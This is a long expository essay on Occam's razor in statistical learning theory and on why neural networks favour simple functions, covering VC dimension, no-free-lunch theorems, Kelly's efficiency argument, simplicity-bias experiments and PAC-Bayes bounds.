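Length enters the calculation only through N, so these numbers don't prove that shorter hypotheses predict better, although Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a related result in 1987 under the title "Occam's Razor". Suppose someone picks 2.1 million hypotheses at random from those that take 200 bits to describe, before seeing any data. If one of them is perfect, 350 examples are again enough. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that Judea Pearl had already made this point in 1978, when he wrote that simplicity was only incidental to such results. In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann derived a parallel guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which picks small classes of complicated hypotheses.

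The learner has to fix the class of hypotheses before seeing the sample. Otherwise, after seeing a coin land HHTHTHHTHT, the learner could choose a class containing only the hypothesis that it was bound to land that way, and that hypothesis would get the best possible guarantee.

Many useful classes are infinite, so counting their members doesn't help. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured capacity by what is now called the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but given two numbers they can't say yes to the lower and no to the higher. Rules of the form "yes between a and b" have a dimension of 2, because no such rule gives yes, no, yes. A class has uniform convergence, whatever the source, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.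 The gap between training error and true error is then at most

c √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

with probability 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension, m is the number of examples and c is a constant.

Capacity can disagree with other measures of simplicity. The rule "yes when sin(ax) is positive" has one adjustable number, a, but the class of all such rules has an infinite VC dimension because, however large n is, some set of n numbers can be labelled in every possible way by adjusting a. Sterkenburg still considers capacity a reasonable measure of simplicity, since a class that can fit fewer patterns is simpler in a natural sense. Capacity also doesn't depend on the language used to describe the hypotheses, so English speakers and Goodman's "grue" speakers will assign the same capacity to the same class. But this also means that capacity can't favour "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are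 grue", since a class containing only one of these hypotheses has a capacity of zero, whichever one it is.

### Sterkenburg's core argument

Sterkenburg uses the theorem about VC dimension in what he calls the core argument for Occam's razor. A learner who wants a guarantee that training error indicates true error, and that the chosen hypothesis is close to the best in its class, must use a class of low capacity. Learners should want these guarantees, so they should keep the class simple.

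The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple, because the guarantees hold for every source. But they ensure only that the learner gets close to the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself be poor. For example, rules that label emails by length alone form a class of low capacity, so a modest sample is enough to find nearly the best one, but it will still be a bad spam filter. Shrinking the class reduces the risk of choosing badly within it but usually makes its best member worse. At the extreme, the class would contain only one hypothesis, leaving nothing to learn. Sterkenburg therefore recommends a class as simple as the learner's prior knowledge allows.

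This is more modest than the usual Occam's razor. It supports limiting the range of hypotheses a scientist considers, but it gives no reason to prefer one class of hypotheses over another of equal capacity, even if one of them contains only hypotheses that every scientist would find bizarre.

### No free lunch

No learner, however clever, can do without prior knowledge altogether. This follows from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which go back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels for four of them. The other four can be labelled in 16 ways, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, one of these labellings is the exact opposite, so the learner would get all four wrong if that labelling were correct. Another learner that makes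 the opposite predictions would get all four right. Averaged over all 16 labellings, every learner gets two right, including one that always prefers the most complicated rule it can find. In general, every learning algorithm does badly on some sources of data on which another algorithm does well.

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded from such results that simplicity can't be a general guide to accuracy. For every domain where the simpler hypothesis predicts better, there is another where it predicts worse.

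Sterkenburg accepts this, but he and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 that another kind of justification is still possible. Empirical risk minimisation takes a sample and a hypothesis class as inputs. If the class has finite VC dimension, then with enough data the method will probably find a hypothesis close to the best in the class, whatever process generates the data. The no-free-lunch theorems apply after the class has been fixed, when the method can fail because every hypothesis in the class is bad. So the guarantee is relative to the class, and no theorem shows which class to choose. Sterkenburg thinks this is enough for a learner who starts with some beliefs and wants to improve them. It won't satisfy a sceptic who asks why anyone should trust those beliefs.

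### Trading fit for simplicity

A learner's prior knowledge is often too vague to justify a small class. Someone separating two kinds of fish by size and brightness may suspect that a polynomial curve divides them but not know its degree. The class of all polynomial curves has infinite VC dimension, so the core argument rules it out.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a sequel with the subtitle *Regularization* that is still a preliminary version, extends the argument to such cases. *Regularisation* means trading fit for simplicity, usually by adding a penalty to the training error. The version he defends is Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *structural risk minimisation*. The learner arranges hypotheses in a sequence of classes, such as curves of degree one, then of degree up to two, and so on. It also gives each class a weight, and the weights add up to at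 most one. It then picks the hypothesis with the lowest total of

training error + c √((dₙ + ln(1/wₙ) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where dₙ is the VC dimension of the first class that contains the hypothesis and wₙ is the weight of that class. The weight term is the price of not settling on one class in advance.

Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The classes have equal weights, the confidence is 95%, and c is 1. The best hypothesis in class 25 has a training error of 8%, and the best in class 100 has 5%.

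| | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best in class 25 | 8 + 5.7 = 13.7 | 8 + 1.8 = 9.8 |
| Best in class 100 | 5 + 10.4 = 15.4 | 5 + 3.3 = 8.3 |

With 10,000 examples, the learner should take the simpler hypothesis, even though it fits worse. With 100,000, the penalties are smaller, so if the training errors stay the same, the learner should take the more complicated one.

The new argument has the same form as the old one. A learner should want guarantees of this kind, and to have them for a very rich class, it must give up some fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg proves that a learner that looks only at training error can't have them for any class of infinite VC dimension. He doesn't prove that every other method fails, and he mentions cross-validation, which tests hypotheses on data held back from fitting, as a possible exception.

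It is harder to explain why a learner should want guarantees that depend on how it arranged the classes. The philosopher John Norton holds that talk of simplicity stands in for particular facts about a domain, so an ordering of curves is useful only if it matches the processes at work there. The mathematics seems to support him, because the guarantee is stronger when the best hypothesis is in an earlier class.

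Sterkenburg answers with what Grünwald calls *luckiness*, meaning that the learner can gain a lot if the ordering suits the domain and loses little if it doesn't. In the case with 10,000 training examples, a learner who ignores the ordering and minimises training error over the largest class has an error term of 10.1 points, wherever the best hypothesis is. Under structural risk minimisation, the term is 5.7 points if the best hypothesis is in class 25 and 10.4 if it is only in class 100. Structural risk minimisation gives the smaller term for 95 of the 100 classes.

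Sterkenburg sees that this isn't enough. If a term of 10.1 points was too large to be useful, so is the unlucky learner's 10.4. So he adds a more practical point, that the learner can usually find out whether it has been lucky. A low training error in an early class is a good sign, while a high one suggests that the hypothesis is bad. If the method picks from a very late class, the ordering was probably unsuitable. In the last two cases the learner can choose different classes, but it will need fresh data, because the guarantee covers only choices made before seeing the sample.

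Sterkenburg admits that this reasoning is partly pragmatic, but maintains that it serves accurate prediction and doesn't assume a simple world. That seems right, but it applies to any ordering by capacity. Someone who filled the first few classes with wildly irregular curves would get the same guarantees and the same advice to favour early classes. The argument gives a learner a reason to have some ordering, but Norton can still say that facts about the domain determine which ordering is better. The argument also doesn't cover neural networks that predict well without explicit regularisation even though their hypothesis class has enormous capacity. Sterkenburg leaves those for later work.

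### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly objects that such arguments are about prediction, and that a false model can predict well. For example, a straight line may predict well when fitted to a slight curve. He also points out that the predictions can go badly wrong when someone adopts a new policy, because the policy may change the source of the data. He asks how the razor could help a scientist find the true theory, and his answer doesn't depend on noise or probability.

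Suppose a scientist wants to know which effects exist in some domain. There are finitely many, but the scientist doesn't know how many. Each one will eventually appear, though it may take arbitrarily long, and effects that don't exist never appear. For example, a physicist whose measurements keep getting more precise may find that a quantity that looked constant has a slight slope, and later that the slope has a slight curve. However precise the measurements are, a smaller effect could still be hidden.

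One scientist always answers with the number of effects seen so far. Another starts by guessing that there is one.

| Effects seen so far | Simplest-first answer | Rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| none, much later | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 1 |
| two | 2 | 2 |
| **Changes of mind** | **2** | **3** |

If no effect appears, the rival eventually has to give up its first guess, since otherwise it would be wrong forever in a world with no effects. But the first effect could appear just after it gives up. In the worst case, the rival changes its mind one more time than the simplest-first scientist, whether the true number of effects is one, two or fifty.

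Kelly's theorem covers every strategy that is sure to reach the truth eventually. He judges strategies by how many false answers they give, how often they change their answer and how late the changes come, and compares their worst cases separately for each number of effects still to appear. A strategy is efficient if it does at least as well as every alternative in all these comparisons. Kelly proves that a strategy is efficient from now on if and only if it gives no answer except the simplest one compatible with the evidence, and keeps that answer for as long as it remains the simplest. The scientist may decline to answer before settling on one. Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson later extended the result to strategies that involve chance.

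*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) explains how the argument also bears on Goodman's riddle. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those examined from some unknown date onwards are blue. Someone who says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up will change their mind at most once. Someone who bets on a switch in 2100 may have to change to "all green" when that year's emeralds turn out to be green, and change again if blue ones appear in 2150. This comparison depends on the list of possibilities, not on which words anyone uses for colours. If the alternatives were "all grue" and "grue until some unknown date, then bleen", the same reasoning would favour "grue". Kelly accepts that simplicity is relative to the question a scientist is asking.

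### Does efficiency give any reason to trust a theory now?

Kelly acknowledges that a scientist who guesses at an unseen effect may be lucky and avoid a change of mind. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an effect exists and will appear soon. A scientist who starts with the answer "none" will then change their mind 0.7 times on average, while one who starts with "one" will do so 0.3 times. Starting with the simple answer is better on average only if that answer is probable enough to begin with, and assuming so would make the argument circular again. Kelly's case therefore rests on the worst outcome, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* complained that the rules of the game, with nature as an adversary, seem designed to make this form of the razor win. Shalizi, who discloses that Kelly is a friend, favours the general idea but writes in *Occam's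 Razor* that the theorems define "complexity" and "faster" in ways that are less than compelling, though he expects this can be fixed.

Fitzpatrick's objection is more serious. Engineers use aerodynamics to judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly tomorrow, but the evidence so far fits equally well with a bizarre variant of the theory on which aircraft that pass today's tests will start crashing tomorrow. If simplicity is the reason for preferring the standard theory, as Kelly thinks it often is, then a justification of simplicity should give passengers some confidence in the flight. Kelly's justification gives them none, because it shows only that scientists who start with the standard theory will reach the truth with fewer changes of mind in the worst case. That is no reason to expect the theory to predict tomorrow's flights better than a rival picked at random from those that fit the evidence.

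Kelly could reply that nobody has solved the problem of induction, and that efficient inquiry is the most anyone can reasonably ask for. Fitzpatrick agrees that there is no accepted solution but doesn't think efficiency is an adequate substitute, because people need theories to act on now as well as to find the truth eventually. Statistical learning theory doesn't help the passengers either. Its guarantees cover limited samples, but only if tomorrow's flights come from the same source as yesterday's, and under the bizarre theory they don't.

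Fitzpatrick suggests that one way to avoid the problem is to follow Sober and give simplicity a smaller role than background knowledge. Engineers would then have to rely on physics, rather than Occam's razor, for reasons to expect air to behave tomorrow as it did yesterday.

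## Why do neural networks tend to learn simple functions?

The guarantees of statistical learning theory depend on low capacity, but neural networks have enormous capacity. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard collection of photographs with random ones and trained networks on them. The networks memorised the random labels almost as quickly as they learned the real ones. A network could therefore fit the real labels with a rule that is useless for new photographs. Networks trained on real labels usually do well on new cases, however, and the functions they learn are often simple. A network's *function* here is the rule that gives its output for every possible input, whatever weights produce that rule.

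Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that neural networks tend to learn simple functions because of how their weights map to functions, and that this bias exists before any training. Other researchers have looked for the source of the bias in the design of the units, the order in which training picks up patterns, and the size of the weights.

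### Many weight settings, few functions

A simple example is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is above zero and "no" otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, the unit has 27 possible settings. Twelve of them output "no" for every input, and four output "yes" for every input. The other 11 settings each produce a different function, such as "yes if both inputs are 1". No setting produces the remaining three of the 16 possible functions, which include "yes if exactly one input is 1". A setting picked at random therefore produces a constant function 59% of the time, although only two of the 16 functions are constant.

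Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the same effect in a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units each. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to their counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. If the curve also holds for functions too rare to be sampled, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

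The common functions were also simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote down a function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and applied Lempel–Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary. This measure is a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. The researchers found similar correlations when they instead used the length of the shortest logical formula for the function.

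They had expected this from a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for many kinds of system, from the folding of RNA to financial models. In the form used for networks, the probability that random weights produce a function f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the ceiling.

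The bound relies on the link between probabilities and code lengths. If the network's design is easy to describe, a short program could run through all the weight settings at some fixed precision, count how often each function occurs, and give a function with probability P a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits. The program and the code word together describe the function completely, so any common function has a short description.

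However, this bound puts no lower limit on the probability of a simple function. It also doesn't show that a network has any bias, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. A system that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability would satisfy the bound too, because a list of outputs describes any of them in 128 bits. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* lists conditions under which researchers expect the bias, including far more inputs than outputs and a simple rule connecting them, but adds that nobody has determined which systems will show it. The evidence for the bias in neural networks comes from sampling.

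### Weakening the bias

The 2018 experiments did not show whether the bias caused good predictions or only accompanied something else that did. To find out, researchers needed a network whose bias they could change. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) made one by changing the *activation function*, which each unit applies to its weighted total before passing it on. The 2018 network used the common ReLU function, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Its bias hardly changes with the size of the weights. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1. A deep tanh network with large weights enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

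Their network again had seven binary inputs and ten layers. They drew its starting weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 1 and 8, chose a target function, and trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs.

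With a standard deviation of 1, the network made few errors on simple targets and usually learned a function simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, it did significantly worse on those targets and usually learned a function more complex than the target. It did badly on very complex targets at both settings.

The network with a weight scale of 8 was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But even this bias was too weak to offset the far greater number of complex functions. Adding ten bits to the description length multiplies the number of functions by about 1,024. If each of these functions is 1,024 times less probable, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function at either level of complexity. This is roughly what happened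 with a weight scale of 1. If each is only 32 times less probable, the network is 32 times as likely to compute a function at the higher level.

Mingard and colleagues also tested whether these probabilities could predict what training would find. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, Bayes' theorem eliminates every function that contradicts the data and leaves the others in their original proportions. Averaged over training sets of m examples, the probability of ending with f is then roughly proportional to

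P(f) (1 − ε)ᵐ,

where P(f) is the probability that random starting weights produce f, and ε is the share of all inputs on which f is wrong. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples.

There were too many functions to do this calculation for each one, so the researchers grouped them by complexity. At each level of complexity, they estimated the second factor from the five most accurate functions they had found, then multiplied it by the chance that a random network would compute a function at that level. They compared these predictions with the functions that 1,000 trained networks had learned. The predictions matched the main trends for both settings of the weights, across different targets and training set sizes.

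The standard deviation of the weights determines both which functions are common among random networks and where training starts, so the chaotic network might have done badly because training goes wrong from such a start. The Bayesian prediction contains no information about training, so its success in both regimes is evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the prediction is approximate and concerns only how complex the learned functions are, not which functions they are.

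On two collections of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), tanh networks with larger starting weights or more layers also predicted worse, and networks of these kinds with random weights computed more complex functions. These networks were too big for the Bayesian calculation, so the evidence is only a correlation between more complex functions and worse predictions. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias toward simple functions much stronger than it is when the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1. They also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training introduces.

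Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, have since described the effect of data in terms of two-part codes. In their account, a network switches to a more complex feature only when there are enough examples that the feature shortens the encoding of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the same order as an ideal two-part compressor.

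### Which networks start out simple?

The tanh results suggest that simplicity depends on the network's design. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) had already tested this in *Neural Redshift*, using untrained networks with a range of designs. They gave each network two continuous inputs and random weights, computed its output at every point on a grid, and treated the result as a grey-scale image. A simple function's image changes slowly from light to dark, while a complex function's image has many fine ripples. They measured complexity by the average frequency of the waves that make up the image, by an equivalent measure based on polynomials, and by compression. The three measures agreed closely.

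Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks of tanh or sine units computed much more complex functions as their depth or weights increased. The difference may come from how single units respond to larger inputs. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so the image keeps its shape and gains contrast, whereas doubling a sine unit's input replaces sin(x) with sin(2x), which has twice as many waves.

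Other components shifted the bias too. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept functions simple at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, made functions more complex. The number of units in a layer made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, worked on it as on any other network, but the trained network was practically useless for prediction.

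Other networks' biases before training also affected what they learned. In one task, the correct answer alternated between yes and no as the sum of the inputs grew, and the researchers made three versions with increasingly fast alternation. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in all three, but they predicted new cases well only in the slowest. Some networks with other activation functions predicted new cases well in all three once the researchers tuned the scale of the signals entering each unit. Others failed however the researchers tuned it, so matching the target's overall complexity was not enough for good predictions.

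Untrained language models show a similar bias. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (the units of text these models process) from copies of GPT-2 with random weights. The sequences were far more repetitive than random text. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler still, while using tanh or sine made them more complex. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that in 2025 researchers designed activation functions that bias a network towards complexity instead.

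These results show that not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues suggest that components such as ReLU became popular because they worked well on real data, which often contains simple patterns. If so, part of the bias comes from decades of trial and error by engineers, most of whom gave other reasons for their choices, such as keeping training calculations stable.

### What does training learn first?

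Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the training error. Researchers have often found that networks trained this way learn simple patterns before complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues in which a network's early progress matched what a linear classifier could achieve, and the network learned more complex functions later. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists related findings, including that networks often learn low frequencies before high ones. Maria Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first classify images by simple statistics, such as the average image in each class, and only later use more complicated relations among pixels.

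A small linear case shows how such an order can come about. Suppose a network has to learn two patterns in its data. It must multiply one input by 4 and another, unrelated input by 1, and both inputs vary equally. If each input has a single weight u and the correct weight is s, gradient descent in very small steps follows

du/dt = s − u.

Starting from zero, both weights cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets in the same time. Now put two layers in the network, so that each input passes through two weights in turn, a and b. What counts is their product u = ab. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If the two start equal, the product follows

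du/dt = 2u(s − u).

When u is small, it grows slowly because each weight's updates are scaled by the other weight, which is also small. This early growth is roughly exponential at the rate 2s, so the network learns the stronger pattern much earlier. The table shows how much of each pattern the network has learned if both products start at 0.001.

| Time | One layer, either pattern | Two layers, strong pattern (s = 4) | Two layers, weak pattern (s = 1) |
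|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% | 96% |

At time 1.5, the two-layer network has barely learned the weak pattern. Its function is simpler than the final one in that it uses almost only one input instead of two. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for deep linear networks in 2014 and showed that, from suitable starting weights, a fully connected network learns separate patterns one after another in this way. Between patterns, the error stays almost level near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the error could still fall. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* notes that researchers have since proposed movement from saddle to saddle as a cause of simplicity bias in many architectures.

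The preference for low frequencies can arise with one layer if the inputs have different variances. If one input has a hundred times the variance of another, gradient descent learns its weight a hundred times as fast. Very wide ReLU networks train approximately like a linear model with a large set of fixed features, among which the low-frequency patterns have the most variance.

In both cases, training first picks up the pattern that is strongest in the data or in the features. It favors patterns with short descriptions only if those patterns are also the strong ones. The order in which the network learns patterns is enough to explain the final function only if training stops before the network has learned the weaker patterns.

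Gradient descent can also determine which of several perfect fits a network ends with. If two thermometers always agree, their inputs to the network are identical, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training that starts from 0 and 0 therefore ends at 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit, but starting from 100 and −100 leads to 101 and −99, which fit just as well. The preference for small weights here depends on both gradient descent and small starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* suggests that in larger networks, the noise and finite step size of ordinary training can erase some of this dependence on the starting weights.

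### Small weights and short programs

Engineers usually encourage small weights directly through *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For the thermometers, weak decay would bring the weights close to 1 and 1, wherever they started. It is less obvious why small weights should make a function simple in any other sense, but Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do in one kind of network.

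The theorem applies to a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same block of layers again and again and gains one position of working memory on each pass. Such a network can run any computer program. Its weights must be multiples of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum. Among all networks of this kind that compute a function f, consider the one with the smallest norm, where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, each raised to the power p. (For p = 2 this is the sum of squares, the usual target of weight decay.) Then

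min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows.

The proof depends on weights having fixed precision. Every weight is either zero or at least δ in size, so a small norm allows only a few non-zero weights. Recording the position of each of the n non-zero weights takes about log₂ n bits, so a program of about n log₂ n bits can reproduce the whole network. For the other direction of the proof, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it. If weights could have unlimited precision, a single small weight could hold a whole program in its decimal places, so a small norm would not imply low complexity.

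The ratio approaches 1 very slowly, at least in Musat's construction. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ, but the construction's main matrix would need about 375,000.

The theorem also concerns only the best possible network, and Musat does not discuss whether training finds it. Even the network with the best trade-off between fit and norm compresses the data well only if the weight decay strength suits the task's complexity. For ordinary networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 result by Arthur Jacot that relates weight norm to the size of the smallest logical circuit that computes the function.

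The theorem also does not explain the bias of random networks. Musat considers looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. As the networks grow, either almost none of them have a small norm, or almost all of them never produce any output. In the first case, the networks could still favour simple functions for some other reason, which Musat leaves open.

### How much does gradient descent add?

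The arguments from the weights-to-functions map and from architecture predict a bias toward simple functions before training, and networks with random weights do have this bias. The explanation based on the order of learning depends on gradient descent. Musat's theorem requires some method of finding small weights, which could be gradient descent with weight decay. All these mechanisms could operate in the same network, so researchers have tried to measure how well networks perform without gradient descent.

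The simplest way to find weights that fit the training data is to guess. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and reported that networks found this way predicted about as well as trained ones. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which says that among all the weight settings that fit the data, those that predict well occupy far more volume than those that predict badly. Teney and colleagues reproduced the result with an ordinary network but not with their network that had no preference among frequencies, so whether the hypothesis holds depends on the architecture.

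Later studies disagreed. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that guessing gave worse predictions than gradient descent. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular simulation and found that, in many models, typical settings that fit the data predicted at least as well as carefully trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko noted in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more.

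Pakman and colleagues tested intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothing. Guessing weights at random is impractical with 600 images in ten categories, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm moves randomly through the space of weights and records each network's accuracy on the training and test images. Each visit to a combination of accuracies adds a penalty that makes a return to it less likely. The total penalty needed to equalise the visits shows how many networks have each combination. The researchers could then find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. These are the results for the smallest of their three networks, compared with gradient descent that used all the training images at every step.

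| Images | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

A learner with no bias would get about 10% of the test images right, however many training images it had fitted. The architecture therefore accounts for a large part of the accuracy in every row, and gradient descent adds to it. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent is largest when data are scarce and generally shrinks as data accumulate. They compared three networks on two collections of images with two forms of gradient descent. In all 12 comparisons, the advantage was smaller with 600 examples than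 with 30, but in four it grew between 300 and 600.

The conclusion also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points, which tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On MNIST, the typical random fit in the table makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of gradient descent grew when measured by this ratio. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the advantage shrank by both measures.

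Small weights can't explain the advantage in this experiment, because every weight was either 1 or −1, so all settings of a given network had the same norm. Gradient descent must have favoured better networks in some other way, possibly through the order in which it learns patterns. The restriction to two values also makes it harder to apply the results to ordinary networks, whose weights vary continuously. The networks had at most about 152,000 weights, and the longest run, for 600 images, took 645 hours, so nobody knows whether the gap would keep narrowing with the amounts of data that engineers normally use.

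## When does the preference help neural networks to generalise, and when does it mislead them?

Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment of 2017 left a puzzle about why neural networks predict new cases well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) summarise the results in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, which is still a preliminary version:

| Labels | Training error | Error on new photographs | Gap |
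|---|---|---|---|
| Real | low | low | low |
| Random | low | high | high |

Low capacity can't explain why the networks did well on real labels. A network with more weights than training examples has enormous capacity in principle, and even the functions that gradient descent can reach must form a rich class. If that class had low capacity, training error would be close to true error for every function in it, whatever the labels. With ten categories and random labels, any function is wrong on about 90% of new cases, so its training error would also have to be near 90%. But the networks' training error on random labels was close to zero.

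Regularisation can't explain why the networks generalise either. Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and two other common regularisation methods, and the networks still predicted real labels very well, though slightly worse than before. With these methods switched on, most of the networks could still fit random labels.

Neural networks and some older methods often predict well after fitting noisy data perfectly, even though a perfect fit ought to be especially harmful when some of the labels are wrong. Researchers call this *benign interpolation*. Suppose 10% of the labels in a source are errors that nobody could predict. Every rule then has a true error of at least 10%. A network that fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, has a training error of zero, so the gap between the two errors is at least ten percentage points however many examples it has seen. Uniform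 convergence would require that gap to shrink towards zero.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern, now known as double descent. When they gave several kinds of learner more capacity, the error on new cases fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, until the learner had just enough capacity to fit all the training data. With even more capacity, the error fell again, in some cases below its earlier minimum. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that the second fall disappears for several of these learners if one measures capacity by the effective number of parameters, but they did not examine deep networks.

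### The usual explanation

Most researchers answer that many functions fit the training data and that training picks a simple one. In Belkin's version, a learner should select the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly. This would explain the second fall in error, because a larger class contains every function in a smaller one, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth as the smaller class's. It would also explain the random labels, since even the smoothest function that fits them is jagged.

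Peter Bartlett and colleagues studied how a perfect fit to noise can be harmless. They found that in some linear models and a simplified kind of two-layer network, the learned function is the sum of a simple part, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. For example, if a temperature record has one faulty reading, a curve can follow the smooth trend everywhere except for a very narrow spike at that reading, and a new measurement will rarely fall inside the spike.

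Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation combines three claims: that training favours some perfect fits over others, that the favoured functions are simple, and that simple functions predict well. They think nobody has justified the last claim. The theorems of statistical learning theory connect good prediction with the capacity of a class of functions, and a class of low capacity can consist entirely of complicated functions. They know of no comparable theorem about a property of single functions, such as a low norm or a short description. These properties also depend on how the function is written down. They argue that calling such properties "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an application of a familiar principle.

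Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that every learner needs an inductive bias and that no bias suits all possible data. But they point out that the classical guarantees limit the gap between training error and true error even if the learner chose a bad hypothesis class. The new explanation works only if the bias suits the data, so it is incomplete until someone explains why the bias suits them.

### Guarantees for compressed networks

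One family of theorems does seem to apply to single functions. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") start from a prior over functions, which the learner fixes before seeing the data, and give stronger guarantees to functions with a higher prior probability. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use a simple bound of this kind in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. If a function with a description of K bits has a prior probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ, then with probability 1 − δ every function satisfies

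true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples.

If a network fits 50,000 labelled photographs perfectly and can be described in 1,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most 8.3%. With a 10,000-bit description, the limit is 26%. If the labels are instead chosen at random from ten categories, recording them takes about 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits in total. Anyone with the photographs and the network could recover the labels, so the network almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. The limit would then be 107%, which guarantees nothing. The same architecture can therefore have a useful error limit when trained on real labels but not when trained on random ones.

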